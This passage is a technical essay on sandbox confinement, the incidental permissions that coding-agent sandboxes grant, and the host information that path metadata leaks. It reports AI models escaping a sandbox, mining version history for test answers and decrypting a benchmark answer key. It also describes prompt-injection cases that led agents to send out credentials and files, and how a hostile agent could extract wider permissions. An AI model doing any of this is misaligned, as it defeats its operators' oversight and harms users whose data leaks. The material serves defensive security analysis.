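# Incidental permissions in sandboxes and the information they leak

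## Confining a program that may be hostile

A sandbox lets a program reach and pass on only what its operator allows. Computer scientists call this confinement. Web browsers sandbox the code that draws web pages, phones sandbox their apps, and companies that sell AI agents (language models that run commands and other tools in a loop to achieve a goal) now sandbox the commands those agents run. Many of these sandboxes deny by default, which means they refuse every operation that their policy, the list of rules they enforce, doesn't allow.

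In practice, a sandbox has to grant more permissions than the job itself calls for. A coding agent that has to edit one project folder needs permission to write there, which is a task permission because the job requires it. But the compiler the agent starts will also look up directory names above the folder, read shared system libraries, and consult language and time-zone files, and it may fail if the sandbox refuses. Permissions like these, which the software needs in order to work but the job itself does not call for, are incidental permissions. They also let the confined program learn about the host (the machine and operating system the sandbox runs on), and a hostile program may be able to use what it learns.

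### Processes, system calls and deny by default

The kernel is the lowest layer of an operating system and has full access to the hardware. Other software runs as processes. The textbook chapter *The Kernel Abstraction* defines a process as a running program with restricted rights. A process needs the kernel's permission to access another process's memory, read or write the disk, or change a hardware setting. The processor supports this division with two modes. It blocks dangerous instructions in user mode, where ordinary programs run, and allows all instructions in kernel mode.

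A process can do arithmetic in its own memory, but it needs a system call to open a file. The Arpaci-Dusseau textbook chapter *Mechanism* (2019) describes how the program puts the number of the service it wants, with the arguments, in an agreed place and executes a special trap instruction. The processor then raises the privilege level and jumps to a fixed entry point in the kernel. The kernel checks the request, carries it out if it is permitted, and returns to user mode. Most operating systems offer a few hundred system calls, while early Unix had around twenty. According to the Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)*, programs generally make these calls through wrapper functions in a library, so a programmer may have only a rough idea of what a program requests from the kernel on a given run.

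This crossing into the kernel is the natural place for a sandbox, because a rule the kernel enforces there applies to the program whatever its code does.

*Mac Sandbox V2 Design Doc*, by kerrnel and rsesek, two engineers on Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Google Chrome, gives a small example of deny by default. Its three-line sample policy states a version number, denies everything, and then allows reading any file under the user's home directory. Few real programs could do much with only that permission. In writing a longer policy, the engineers weigh compatibility risk against security risk. Loosening the policy makes it less likely that the browser will break when an Apple update changes which resources a system library uses, but it also puts more dangerous resources within an attacker's reach.

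### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), written long before browsers existed, considers a customer who gives private data to a service, meaning a program that somebody else owns. Operating systems could already stop the service from accessing data that the customer had not granted, but they could not stop it from passing the customer's input to its owner. If a service does its job badly, the customer has the bad output as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson gave the name "confinement problem" to the task of constraining an arbitrary program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller.

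Total isolation would be enough to confine a program that keeps no memory from one run to the next. Under this rule, the program may not call any other program. Lampson counted as a call any transfer of control that the confined program causes, so the rule also forbids system calls. He called it "quite impractical". Banning only explicit system calls would not be enough, because a program can make the kernel do work without requesting it, for instance when the system moves the program's memory to and from disk or divides up processor time, and another program may be able to observe the effect.

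One of Lampson's examples of leaks bears directly on incidental permissions. A service creates a temporary file while it works and gives the service's owner access to it. The owner checks for the file at suitable intervals and reads the data before the service finishes and the file is deleted. Lampson considered creating a temporary file legitimate and thought a ban would unreasonably constrain the computing a service can do. The customer didn't ask for the file, but the software needs it. The system can prevent this leak fairly easily by allowing the file and forbidding the service to share it. Lampson expected the hard part to be finding every kind of storage that the system maintains.

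Lampson's more workable rule lets a confined program call other programs if each is either confined too or trusted not to leak. The kernel has to be trusted because nothing can confine it, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. He also acknowledged that a program that works unconfined may not work when confined. Companies are reluctant to accept this in commercial products. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can retry a command outside the sandbox if the restrictions make it fail and the user gives permission, though administrators can disable this.

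### The enforcement tools

On macOS the kernel enforces sandbox policies, according to *Sandboxing on macOS* (2024). Developers often call the interface Seatbelt, which is different from the App Sandbox for apps from Apple's store. According to Chromium's description of how it uses Seatbelt, a policy is a series of rules that allow or deny access to specific resources, and it applies to a process and its children. The process can still use any file it opened before the policy took effect, so a common pattern is to open what the program needs and then apply the policy.

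Landlock does a similar job on Linux, and a process can apply it to itself without administrator rights. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes rules that permit specified actions on a branch of the file tree or on a network port. A process can add restrictions later but can never remove them, and its children inherit them. With one exception, Landlock denies by default only the kinds of action that the policy's author has listed as handled, so that a kernel update doesn't break existing programs. It cannot yet restrict some operations at all, such as looking up a file's metadata.

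Seccomp, also on Linux, filters the system calls themselves. A filter can check a call's number and argument values but cannot follow a pointer into the program's memory. Programs pass file names to the kernel as pointers, so seccomp can forbid opening files altogether but cannot, on its own, allow one file and refuse another. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". Filtering is meant to reduce how much of the kernel a program can reach, and with it the number of kernel bugs an attacker could exploit.

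According to the Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)*, a namespace wraps a system-wide resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own copy. The eight types cover resources such as mounted file systems, process numbers, network devices, user numbers and the machine's name. A container is a group of processes that shares the host's kernel but has its own view of files, processes and the network. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes Docker, a widely used container system, as combining namespaces, seccomp filters and control groups (a Linux mechanism for limiting resource use) into reusable images. A virtual machine has its own guest kernel, which receives the confined program's system calls. The host deals with the virtual machine from outside.

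Sandboxes with stronger separation take longer to start. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock, a process sandbox that combines Landlock and seccomp, and Wang's company develops it. They report that it starts in about 6 milliseconds, compared with about 30 for the launchers firejail and bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker, a lightweight virtual machine, and 300 for Docker without administrator rights. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so developers have a good reason to choose a light sandbox on the user's own machine. For hostile workloads from many customers on shared hardware, Wang and Zheng still recommend the lightweight virtual machine.

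### Filtering the real system or building another

These tools support two designs. A filtering sandbox, such as Seatbelt or Landlock, leaves the real file tree in place and allows or denies each operation on it. A constructed view is a separate file tree or system state that the operator builds for the confined program, containing only what the operator puts there. Namespaces and virtual machines make constructed views possible.

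Anthropic's products use both operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines. Claude Code on macOS runs commands under Seatbelt, and by default those commands can read the entire computer except certain denied directories but can write only in the working directory. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, executes code in a virtual machine with its own kernel, file system and process table. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, only the user's chosen workspace and one configuration folder on the host are visible from inside the virtual machine.

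Filtering sandboxes and constructed views differ most clearly in how they handle incidental permissions. Suppose a program will not start without reading the time-zone setting. A filtering sandbox can refuse the read, and the program fails, or allow it, and the program gets the host's true setting. The builder of a constructed view can also supply a neutral setting that keeps the program running and reveals nothing about the host, but somebody must then supply everything else the software needs. The two designs can overlap. Sandlock, for example, leaves the real file tree in place but can replace the status file in which Linux reports the machine's memory with one containing its own figures.

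### The adversary and the directions of leakage

Incidental permissions matter most when the adversary is a program that the operator has agreed to run inside the sandbox. Such a program reads everything it is permitted to read, draws inferences from it, and has time to do so. It can begin without exploiting a flaw in the kernel.

An AI agent can behave as a hostile program even when its model is not malicious. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model as completely untrusted, because an attacker can steer its output by planting instructions in material it reads. The paper also assumes that the attacker knows the agent's source code and default file locations. That seems right, since hoping that a program will not know where to look gives an operator little protection.

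Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox to complete a task, search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise the benchmark they were taking and decrypt its answer key. The version history search is instructive here because the model used an ordinary part of a software project as a source of answers. Anthropic judges that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal.

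Published tests of sandboxes usually address a narrower problem than confining a hostile program. Wang and Zheng assume that attackers may influence the confined code, but they leave side channels (ways to learn about a victim by observing its effects) and kernel flaws out of scope. Sandlock passed all ten of their checks, which establish that it refuses what the policy forbids and that permitted operations work. The checks do not measure what a program can learn from the reads that the policy permits.

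Information can leak in three directions. One is from the host to the confined program, which then has information about the machine, its owner or its other software. Most incidental permissions matter first because they allow this kind of leak.

Information can also leak from the program to the outside. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt, and in 24 of 25 runs the agent read cloud credentials and sent them to an external address. The credentials leaked from the host to the program and then to the outside, and blocking either step would have protected them. Outbound traffic is harder to block when the software needs it. Claude Cowork must contact Anthropic's own service to work, so its sandbox allowed that traffic. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a workspace file could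 make the agent upload other files to an attacker's account on the same service. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that passes only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token.

Finally, information can leak from one confined program to another, which matters because some designs depend on keeping two programs apart. Wang and Zheng describe splitting an agent's task so that the stage that reads private data has no network access, and the stage with network access can receive that data only through an explicit pipe. Any unplanned path between the stages defeats this separation. Landlock can block signals and some socket connections from a sandbox to processes outside it, which are facilities built for communication. But two programs on one machine also share a processor, memory and often a kernel, and these can carry information too.

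### Bits, surprisal and entropy

Leaks can be compared in bits, the unit of information from information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948. An observer gains one bit by learning the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. In general, an observer who gave an event probability p and then learns that it happened gains −log₂ p bits, a quantity called the surprisal. An event with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits, and a certain event carries none.

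Surprisal belongs to a single answer. The average over both answers to a yes-or-no question, before the observer knows which will come, is the binary entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose a confined program can find out whether its host has a certain accounting package, which is installed on one machine in eight. A yes gives the program 3 bits of information, and a no gives it −log₂(7/8), or about 0.19 bits. The average is H(1/8) = (1/8 × 3) + (7/8 × 0.19), about 0.54 bits. If half of all machines had the package, the average would be 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. If one in a thousand had it, the average would be only about 0.011 bits, but a yes would give almost 10, so a rare feature reveals very little about most hosts but a lot about the few that have it.

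The probability p depends on what the observer already knows. Pirch and colleagues would assume that an attacker knows the standard layout of macOS, and such an attacker learns nothing by finding a folder that every Mac has. For the same reason, surprisals can simply be added only when the facts are independent. If nearly everyone with the accounting package also has a certain printer driver, finding the driver after the package adds little information. Bits also don't measure harm. A list of installed fonts may carry many bits and still be useless to an attacker, while a single bit can reveal whether the machine belongs to the company the attacker is looking for.

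## Why sandboxed programs need permissions that their task does not

A permission pairs an operation, such as reading, with a resource, such as a folder or a server. Whether it is incidental depends on the job, the program and the sandbox. Assume these are fixed and that tests decide whether the job succeeded. A permission is a task permission if no program in any sandbox could pass the tests without it. It is incidental if this program fails in this sandbox without it, but the job could succeed without it using another program or sandbox. It is over-broad if this program can still pass without it or with a narrower permission.

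A bug differs from all of these because it gives access that the policy's author never meant to give. OpenBSD (2026), a free, security-focused Unix-like system, fixed a possible case in March. Its sandbox has a built-in exception that lets programs read time-zone files, which is an incidental permission. The fix added a check that a file path starting in the time-zone directory does not lead outside it, since such a path could let a program use the exception to read other files.

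### Testing a permission by removing it

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for detecting unnecessary permissions in the instruction files that software projects keep for coding agents. An attacker can use these files to make an agent ask for access it does not need. A language model turns the instructions into a list of permissions. The system then removes one permission at a time, runs the agent on the same task with and without it, and applies the same tests to both results. If both pass, the task did not need the permission. In the paper's example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, but the instruction file tells it to upload an archive first. The agent can rename the function without reading the archive, running the transfer tool or connecting to the server. In the evaluation, the system flagged all 314 malicious files and wrongly flagged 3 of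 85 harmless ones.

Removing a permission to test whether a program needs it can mislead when permissions overlap or can replace each other. If a program may read a whole directory, removing its permission to read one file there changes nothing, so Aletheia checks that each removal takes some access away. Permissions that can replace each other are harder to test. Python looks for a temporary directory in several places and uses the first that works. Removing access to any one of them does no harm, so each would seem unnecessary if tested alone, but removing access to all of them breaks the program.

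This experiment can identify an over-broad permission, but it can't distinguish a task permission from an incidental one. To tell those two apart, somebody has to look for another way of doing the job. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) did this for the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Their strictest policy limits network access to a fixed list, makes most of the file system read-only and removes administrator rights. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 tasks, so the access that the policy removed was over-broad for them. For another 32, the original solution failed but the team could write one that complied, so the missing access was incidental. The remaining 7 had no compliant solution because the policy forbade something the task required. The policy changes many permissions at once, so these results apply to bundles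 of permissions, not single ones.

A careless test can make an incidental permission look like one that the task needs. Davidovich and colleagues found five tasks whose tests required details that the tasks themselves did not. After they repaired the tests, agents' success rate on one task under the strict policy rose from 0% to 80.6%.

### Temporary directories, package mirrors and the whole disk

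Compilers and interpreters often write intermediate files that are not part of the task, so permission to write temporary files is usually incidental. But most programs need only some writable space, not the /tmp folder shared by all software on the machine. *Sandboxing*, from the documentation of Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, says that commands on Linux normally get a fresh, empty /tmp that Zed clears between calls. On macOS, each conversation with the agent gets its own temporary directory. Where a sandbox can provide separate temporary space, access to the shared folder is over-broad. But a program with the path /tmp written into its code does need the shared folder if it runs under a filter that cannot substitute another one, so for that program the permission is incidental.

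Access to a package mirror, a server that holds copies of software packages, can be a task permission, an incidental permission, or unnecessary. If the job is to upgrade a library to its newest release, the program needs a source of packages to do its task. If the job is to correct a function and run the tests, the build tool may still contact the mirror because the machine lacks a library. The permission is then incidental, and the operator can remove the need for it by installing the library beforehand. If all the libraries are already installed and the tool only checks for updates, the program doesn't need the mirror. None of these cases requires access to the rest of the internet.

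Permission to read the whole disk is over-broad for an ordinary coding job. It includes the incidental permissions that the tools need, but common developer tools can run with a shorter list of readable directories. The removal test should therefore compare whole-disk access with such a list. A crude version of the test compares it with no read access at all, which makes whole-disk access seem necessary because a program that can read nothing cannot load its libraries. Reading the whole disk can be a task permission when the job is to inspect the machine. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which documents the sandbox of the company's coding agent Codex, reserves this access for policies that intentionally need broad reading, and gives the example of a policy named "audit".

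### One command from launch to output

Suppose an agent runs a short Python script in a project folder. The script downloads a table of exchange rates and writes a dated summary to the folder. The task requires permission to read and write in the folder and to connect to one server.

To run a Python script, the kernel first opens the Python interpreter and starts the dynamic loader, a program that finds the shared libraries the interpreter needs and loads them into memory. A deny-by-default policy must allow the process to execute the interpreter and to read the loader, the libraries and Python's standard modules, or the script cannot start.

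Python next has to find the script. Programs commonly convert a path to its full, standard form, which involves looking at each directory above the file. The library function `realpath()` does this conversion, and Chromium's macOS policy allows metadata reads across the entire file tree with the comment "Allow realpath() to work". *seatbelt-sandboxer*, a guide to writing Seatbelt policies from the security firm Trail of Bits, warns that without metadata access a program may report that an existing file does not exist.

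The interpreter and its libraries also use device nodes, special files through which programs reach devices and kernel services. One discards whatever a program writes to it, and another supplies random numbers. Some library functions read procfs to find out how much memory is free or how many processors the machine has. The GNU C library, which most Linux programs use, reads the process's own memory map as part of a security check on text formatting.

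The script needs the time-zone file to write the date, and perhaps language files for the names of months. Most policies for AppArmor, a Linux security module that restricts programs by file path, include a set of base rules that let programs read these files. One reason is that a program that detects corruption of its own memory should be able to log an alert with the correct date. A normal run would never need the permission for this purpose, so the removal test would not reveal this need.

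The download requires name resolution, which translates the server's name into a network address. The program reads configuration files that list name servers and known hosts, then contacts a name server or, on macOS, a system service that does the lookup. For an encrypted connection, the program also needs the trust store, a collection of certificates it uses to check the server's identity. If the script saves the download before processing it, it needs temporary space. It then writes the summary to the project folder and a message to the terminal. The terminal is another device node, though the process may already have it open from launch.

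If the agent had then recorded the change with git, a version-control tool, it would have needed more permissions. Agent Safehouse, a free tool that generates Seatbelt policies for coding agents, lets git read the user's git settings, a settings file for the remote-login program SSH, and SSH's list of known servers, but not the private keys. To record a change, git needs an author's name, which it normally takes from the user's settings, but it uses the list of known servers only when it contacts a server.

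### How policies grow

Few people could write such a list from memory. Trail of Bits recommends starting with a policy that denies nearly everything, running the application, revising the policy when something fails, and repeating until the application works normally. A program whose subcommands do very different things, such as building a website and serving it, should have a separate policy for each subcommand. Failures can be hard to interpret because a refused operation may appear as a crash, a missing file, or a program that hangs while it waits for a system service.

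Logging makes it easier to find out which permissions a program needs. On OpenBSD, a program can use the system call pledge to declare which of about three dozen groups of operations it will need, and the kernel normally kills it if it attempts anything else. *Tips on using OpenBSD's pledge and unveil in perl scripts* (2024) recommends an "error" setting to programmers who don't know what their script needs. With this setting, the script keeps running after a refused operation, and the system log records what it lacked. Anthropic likewise advises users of Claude Code to start with minimal permissions, review the log of violations and add permissions as needed.

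Developers keep adding permissions for years after release. In January 2017, Cook reported in *base abstraction missing glibc /proc/$pid/ things* that AppArmor's base rules lacked "yet more" of the files that the GNU C library needs, and the maintainers added them. They had earlier added a directory of translations that one Linux distribution used and a new location for the system's logging socket. Codex's developers started from Chrome's macOS policy and had to allow semaphores, which coordinate processes, because Python's multiprocessing module needs them.

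People report missing permissions because they break programs, but unnecessary permissions break nothing, so policies built from such reports grow more easily than they shrink. Developers can still cut permissions with effort. In February 2026, the Codex developers narrowed a default that had let restricted commands read all of macOS's /System directory. The following month, OpenBSD withdrew a special pledge permission for temporary files. This had seemed complicated for years, but the developers removed its uses from the base system within two weeks, and 18 add-on packages that relied on it also received fixes. Programs must now request ordinary file access, which the unveil system call can limit to the temporary folder.

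If a developer builds a policy by allowing each refused operation in the log until the errors stop, a hostile program can gain the permissions an attacker wants by attempting operations that need them. The same can happen during normal use, since Claude Code lets the user permanently allow a blocked network request. Zed requires the agent to give a reason for any wider access and advises users to decide whether it makes sense, but a hostile agent could give a misleading reason.

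### Policies in use in 2026

Coding agents are useful to compare because their makers face the same problem and have handled it differently. The table shows the documented behaviour of six sandboxes.

| Sandbox and setting | What commands can read | Temporary space | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Safehouse, default | System runtime files, developer tools, the project | Allowed | Open |
| OpenAI's Codex, custom policy with ":minimal" | Platform and runtime files, plus what the policy lists | Only if the policy lists it | Off unless the policy enables it |
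| xAI's Grok Build, "strict" | Working directory and system paths | Allowed | Blocked for child processes on Linux, not on macOS |
| AGNTCY's SHADI, default | Built-in list and the workspace | Only if the operator adds it | Blocked |
| Anthropic's Claude Code, sandbox on | Whole computer except denied directories | Only if the user adds it | Approved domains |
| Zed, default | Most of the file system | Private temporary space | Blocked until the user approves |

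Agent Safehouse's *Policy Architecture* describes a policy that starts by denying everything and then adds layers of permissions. One of the first is a system-runtime layer that covers macOS's own programs, temporary directories and communication between processes. Later layers cover programming languages, git and the particular agent. The project also publishes a prompt that users can give a language model to have it write a custom policy. The prompt describes the system-runtime file as "large and non-obvious" and tells the model to copy it whole because it "is already minimal."

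Agent Safehouse's developer spent many hours working out the permissions that agents need, but the file is minimal only by the project's own standard. The project's *Overview & Philosophy* puts agents' productivity ahead of "paranoid lockdown" and gives a test for each rule: "Does the agent need this to do its job?" That test doesn't distinguish what the job requires from what the software happens to need. It also can't justify the open network access, which the project allows so that agents can reach package registries and other services. The project acknowledges that it doesn't fully protect against an agent sending out files it is allowed to read.

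OpenAI defines ":minimal" as the platform and runtime paths that common tools need. On Linux, the source code implements it as a list of whole directories, including those for system programs, configuration and libraries. A custom policy sets access to temporary space separately. In May 2026, OpenAI described the built-in ":workspace" policy as allowing writes inside the workspace. By July, the description also included the system's temporary directories.

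xAI's *Sandbox* describes four sandboxed settings for the company's coding agent, Grok Build. Only "strict", which xAI recommends for untrusted projects, confines reading to the working directory and system paths. The other three allow reading everywhere, and the sandbox as a whole is off by default. Even "strict" keeps the agent's own settings folder writable so that sessions can persist, which serves the product and has nothing to do with the user's job.

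AGNTCY's *SHADI Sandbox (MVP)* documents an open-source agent launcher that has a list of readable locations compiled into it, which its developers call a read floor. A process needs this floor to read the loader, the trust store and the name-resolution files. On Linux the floor includes all of /usr and /etc, and on macOS it includes /Library and the Homebrew package manager's folder. SHADI can print a session's policy, but the printout omits the floor, so an operator who reviews it will underestimate what the agent can read. The printout can also mislead on Windows, where it shows paths the operator has denied although SHADI does not yet enforce those denials.

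Claude Code and Zed avoid most incidental read failures by letting commands read nearly everything, and rely more on restricting writes and network access. This is a reasonable way to protect a machine from damage, but it protects private data less well once the user approves a network destination, because the program may already have read far more than its task required. Zed's developers say they designed their sandbox to hold against a motivated attacker who controls the project's files, and such an attacker would benefit from the broad default read access.

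OpenBSD has had built-in exceptions since the first version of pledge, which let a program open the time-zone files regardless of what it had declared. The June 2026 manual for *pledge(2)* describes narrower exceptions that only the internal code of the standard C library can use, and many of them apply only when the program has declared a related need. They cover a few files, including the time zone, the null device, and the name-resolution and user-account files. A program's own code cannot open these files through the exceptions, though it can still ask the library for the local time. Like SHADI's floor, the exceptions apply regardless of which paths the program has listed as accessible. However, OpenBSD's manual names them individually, while SHADI's floor consists mostly of entire directories.

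### Does functionality force these permissions?

Developers usually defend incidental permissions by pointing out that software breaks without them. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Software performs operations that its job does not call for.
2. A deny-by-default sandbox refuses those operations unless a rule allows them.
3. The software fails when the sandbox refuses them.
4. The operator cannot change the software.
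5. The sandbox can satisfy the software only by giving it the host's own resource.

If all five hold, the operator has to give the program access to parts of the host that the job does not involve.

Software clearly performs such operations. Pledge has a setting that only lets a process compute on memory it already has and then exit, but a compiler or a Python script could not run that way.

Some access comes from the enforcement tool rather than from the program's task or code. Landlock cannot block metadata lookups, so every program under it can make them, even if the program does not need them and the policy does not grant them. Under Landlock, SHADI also cannot hide one file in a directory that it has made readable. An operator who wants to hide one configuration file therefore cannot grant the whole directory and must list the other files that the software needs. Seatbelt checks a file's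 real location, which may differ from the path the program uses if that path contains a link, so Agent Safehouse adds permissions for the real location and the directories above it.

A program that is refused a permission does not always fail. Python can fall back on another temporary directory, and an agent can look for another method. Davidovich and colleagues ran twelve agents without telling them about the restrictions, which the agents encountered only as ordinary errors. Under the strict policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and average costs rose by 16% to 167%. The agents still completed many tasks, so more access would often have made a run faster and less expensive, but was not essential to finishing the task.

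The people who run a sandbox can't always change the software inside it. OpenBSD's developers maintain both the kernel and the base programs, so they could rewrite those programs when they withdrew the permission for temporary files. A company that sandboxes somebody else's compiler usually has to use it as it is.

The weakest of the five claims is that only the host's own resource will work. Zed provides a fresh /tmp on Linux, so a program that needs that path can use it without access to the shared folder. A sandbox can also provide a constructed view of many other files.

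The argument therefore justifies giving nearly any unmodified program access to a loader and libraries. It justifies broad metadata access only where the enforcement tool has no finer control. It does not justify letting an ordinary coding job read the whole disk, because Codex and SHADI both support common tools with less access. Even SHADI's minimum permissions are partly a matter of convenience, since a program that needs the name-resolution files in /etc does not need everything else there.

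### How often policies allow too much

The best count of over-broad permissions comes from *A Study of Application Sandbox Policies in Linux* (Dunlap, Enck and Reaves, 2022). It compared 283 desktop applications available through both Flatpak and Snap, two systems that package Linux applications with sandbox policies. An application should need roughly the same access in either system, so a difference suggests that one policy is wrong. About three-quarters of the applications differed in at least one broad category, such as files, devices or network.

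An expert then manually tested the applications whose file or network permissions differed between the two systems. If a permission seemed unnecessary, the expert removed it and tried the application again. The Snap version of the firefighting game *Mr. Rescue* had access to the user's home folder, but everything still worked without that access, including saving scores. The results are lower bounds because they leave out applications that had the same unnecessary permission in both systems.

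| Permission | Too little, Flatpak | Too little, Snap | Too much, Flatpak | Too much, Snap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 10 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| Network | 9 | 0 | 5 | 37 |

Dunlap and colleagues found network permissions that were too broad in 42 cases and too narrow in 9, and file permissions that were too broad in 15 and too narrow in 17. They concluded that too much and too little access were almost equally common, but this fits only the file permissions. Fifteen of the 37 Snap applications with unneeded network access came from the KDE desktop project and requested identical permissions, which suggests that a maintainer reused one policy for all of them. The people who package an application are often not its developers, and they may not know what the application needs or be able to change it.

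These figures cover only the permissions that an application's policy declares, but a platform may give others to every application. In the study, for example, Snap applications had to request access to the desktop's settings service, while Flatpak gave it automatically. Dunlap and colleagues found 68 applications in which only the Snap version declared access to other programs in the user's session, and they attribute the difference to this service. A count of declared permissions therefore makes those Flatpak versions look more restricted than they were.

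Davidovich and colleagues provide newer evidence about administrator rights, which agents on Terminal-Bench normally have. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna model, running in Codex, lost only those rights, its success rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6%. Adding the network and file restrictions and a fuller lockdown of privileges lowered it to 53.9%. Each figure is based on three attempts per task and is reported without a margin of error, but most of this agent's drop came from losing administrator rights, which at least 82 of the 89 tasks do not need.

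## What path metadata reveals

Almost every program looks up file paths, so a sandbox can rarely refuse all such lookups. A lookup returns path metadata, meaning facts about a file other than its contents: whether it exists, its name, type, size and owner, and timestamps such as when it last changed. A hostile program learns little from the few directories above a project, but if it may look up any path on the machine, it can learn what software the machine's owner uses and when.

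### How programs work out where they are

To open /Users/maria/atlas/report.py, the kernel resolves the path one component at a time. It starts at the root directory, written "/", and looks for an entry called Users. If that entry is a directory the process has permission to search, the kernel looks there for maria, and so on until it reaches the file. If a component is a symbolic link, which points to another path, the kernel continues from where the link points. Unix systems have separate permissions for passing through a directory and for listing the names in it, so with a file's exact name, a process can sometimes open the file in a directory it cannot list.

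The kernel walks the path itself when a program opens a file, so a filtering sandbox can let the program open the file without letting it read the metadata of the directories on the way. But a program sometimes has to retrace the walk to convert its own location to the standard form, for example to find modules stored beside it. It then reads the metadata of each component in turn and replaces any link with its target. If the sandbox denies access to the metadata of /Users, the program may stop there, even though it has permission to read everything in its project.

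*OS sandbox*, seal's documentation of a coding agent's sandbox, names three tools that fail on macOS for this reason: the version-control tool jj, the JavaScript runtime Node and the package manager nix. The sandbox therefore allows metadata reads on every directory above a path that the user has granted. Each rule matches one exact path, so the rule for /Users lets a program look up that directory but not list it or look up another person's folder inside it.

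Agent Safehouse (2026) uses the same approach for the home folder. By default, a program can read the metadata of the home folder and every directory above it, but it can't list the home folder or read private files in it unless a more specific rule allows this. The defaults are looser for .config and .cache, where programs keep settings and temporary copies of data. Tools can read these two directories themselves to find standard locations. Reading a directory normally means listing the names in it, and these names often match programs that the user has run. Users who don't want to disclose them can add their own rules, which load last and can narrow the defaults.

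Chromium's single rule for the whole file tree is simpler to maintain, since nobody has to work out which parent directories a program will need. But it lets the program look up metadata for any path on the disk, whereas exact-path rules limit it to a handful of directories whose names it mostly knows already.

### What Landlock cannot restrict

On Linux, a Landlock policy cannot make this distinction. According to the October 2026 version of Salaün's documentation, Landlock cannot yet restrict some file actions in nine families of system calls. Three of these families matter most for disclosure: stat returns a file's metadata, access reports whether the process could read, write or execute a file, and chdir moves the process into a directory. Others lock a file or change its permissions, owner or timestamps, and only the system's ordinary permission checks apply to these.

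When a process opens a file, Landlock looks for a rule on that file or on any directory above it. Within one set of rules, a single match that grants the action is enough. Unlike the kernel's path walk, Landlock's check does not stop the process at a directory along the way.

Ali Polatel, who works on another Linux sandbox, showed the effect in 2024. Under a policy that allowed access only to system folders, Polatel could enter /tmp but not list its contents. Polatel thought this was at most a potential leak, because it revealed only that the directory existed. In *Re*, a reply on the same security mailing list, Salaün (2024) called it a documented limitation that Landlock's developers planned to address. Salaün said that Landlock can already protect users' data and that only metadata remains uncontrolled, but acknowledged that tools built on Landlock may mislead users into thinking the tools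 block this kind of access.

Since Polatel's report, Landlock has gained controls over more network traffic, connections to other programs through socket files, administrator privileges and namespaces, but as of October 2026 it still had none over metadata. In January, Tingmao Wang (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 0/5] landlock*, wrote that matching the isolation of a separate file view would require control over the path walk. In April, *[PATCH 2/5] landlock* proposed new rights to restrict changes to a file's permissions and owner, but the October documentation still lists both as impossible to restrict. According to the patch, the planned rights for reading and writing metadata depend on changes to several hooks, the points where the kernel lets a security module check an operation. An earlier attempt had stalled over the same problem. For now, an operator who wants to hide file names from a program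 under Landlock has to add a constructed view.

### What each fact can disclose

| Fact | What it can disclose |
|---|---|
| Name | The user's account name, the names of projects and clients, the program that made a folder |
| Existence | Whether the user has a particular program or document |
| Type | Whether a name is a file, a directory, a link or a device |
| Size | How much data the user has stored, or which version of a known file is installed |
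| Owner | Which account a file belongs to, and whether several people use the machine |
| Times | When the user last changed a document, added a file or installed a program |

A confined program often has some of this information before it looks anything up. If its working directory is /Users/maria/atlas, the path alone reveals an account name and a project name. Exact-path rules on the parent directories mainly add owners and times. For example, the home folder's modification time shows when someone last added, removed or renamed something directly inside it. This reveals little, but a program that can check repeatedly will learn when such changes happen.

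With wider access, timestamps can reveal much more. *SandScout* (Deshotels, Deaconescu et al., 2016) analysed the policy that confines all third-party apps on iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Apple's policy language separates permission to read a file's contents from permission to read its metadata, so a policy can grant only the latter. In iOS 9.0.2, any app could read the metadata of every directory on the device. The team counted this among seven classes of vulnerability, which they confirmed on version 9.3.1 and reported to Apple. According to a summary by NC State University, where some of the team worked, an app could, for example, infer when photos were taken without opening them.

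### "Not permitted" and "does not exist"

A program that asks for a file outside its sandbox can get different errors on different operating systems. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, which explains how an open-source project runs Claude Code in a sandbox, gives the example of trying to read a credentials file. On Linux, where the sandbox gives each command a constructed view of the filesystem, trying to read a credentials file outside that view returns "No such file or directory". On macOS, under Seatbelt, it typically returns "Operation not permitted".

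Magpie describes the outcome as the same because the program cannot read the file in either case, but the error can still reveal that the file exists. If a filter answers "not permitted" for real files and "does not exist" for missing ones, every refusal confirms that there is a file. A filter can prevent this by refusing before anything looks for the file, so that real and missing names get the same answer. According to Magpie, Seatbelt does this. The error then reveals that a rule covers the path, but not whether anything is there. Landlock cannot offer the same protection because it does not control path lookup.

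In a constructed view, a forbidden file and a missing file both produce "does not exist", which is true within that view. This response also tends to break less software than a permission error, because many programs use their defaults when a settings file is missing but stop when they are denied access to it.

A constructed view hides only the paths it leaves out. By default, seal's Linux sandbox includes the host's real /usr and /etc directories, so commands can see the names of much of the installed software. The sandbox also protects likely secrets in the project folder, such as private keys, by placing an empty device over each file. A command that tries to read one normally gets nothing, but it can still see the file's name and learn from it that the project has a private key.

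### How much a thousand names can carry

The entropy formula sets a limit on what existence alone can reveal. Suppose a program may ask about 1,000 names, and each is present on 5% of machines, independently of the others. A name that is present gives −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.32 bits, and an absent one gives about 0.074 bits. The average for one name is:

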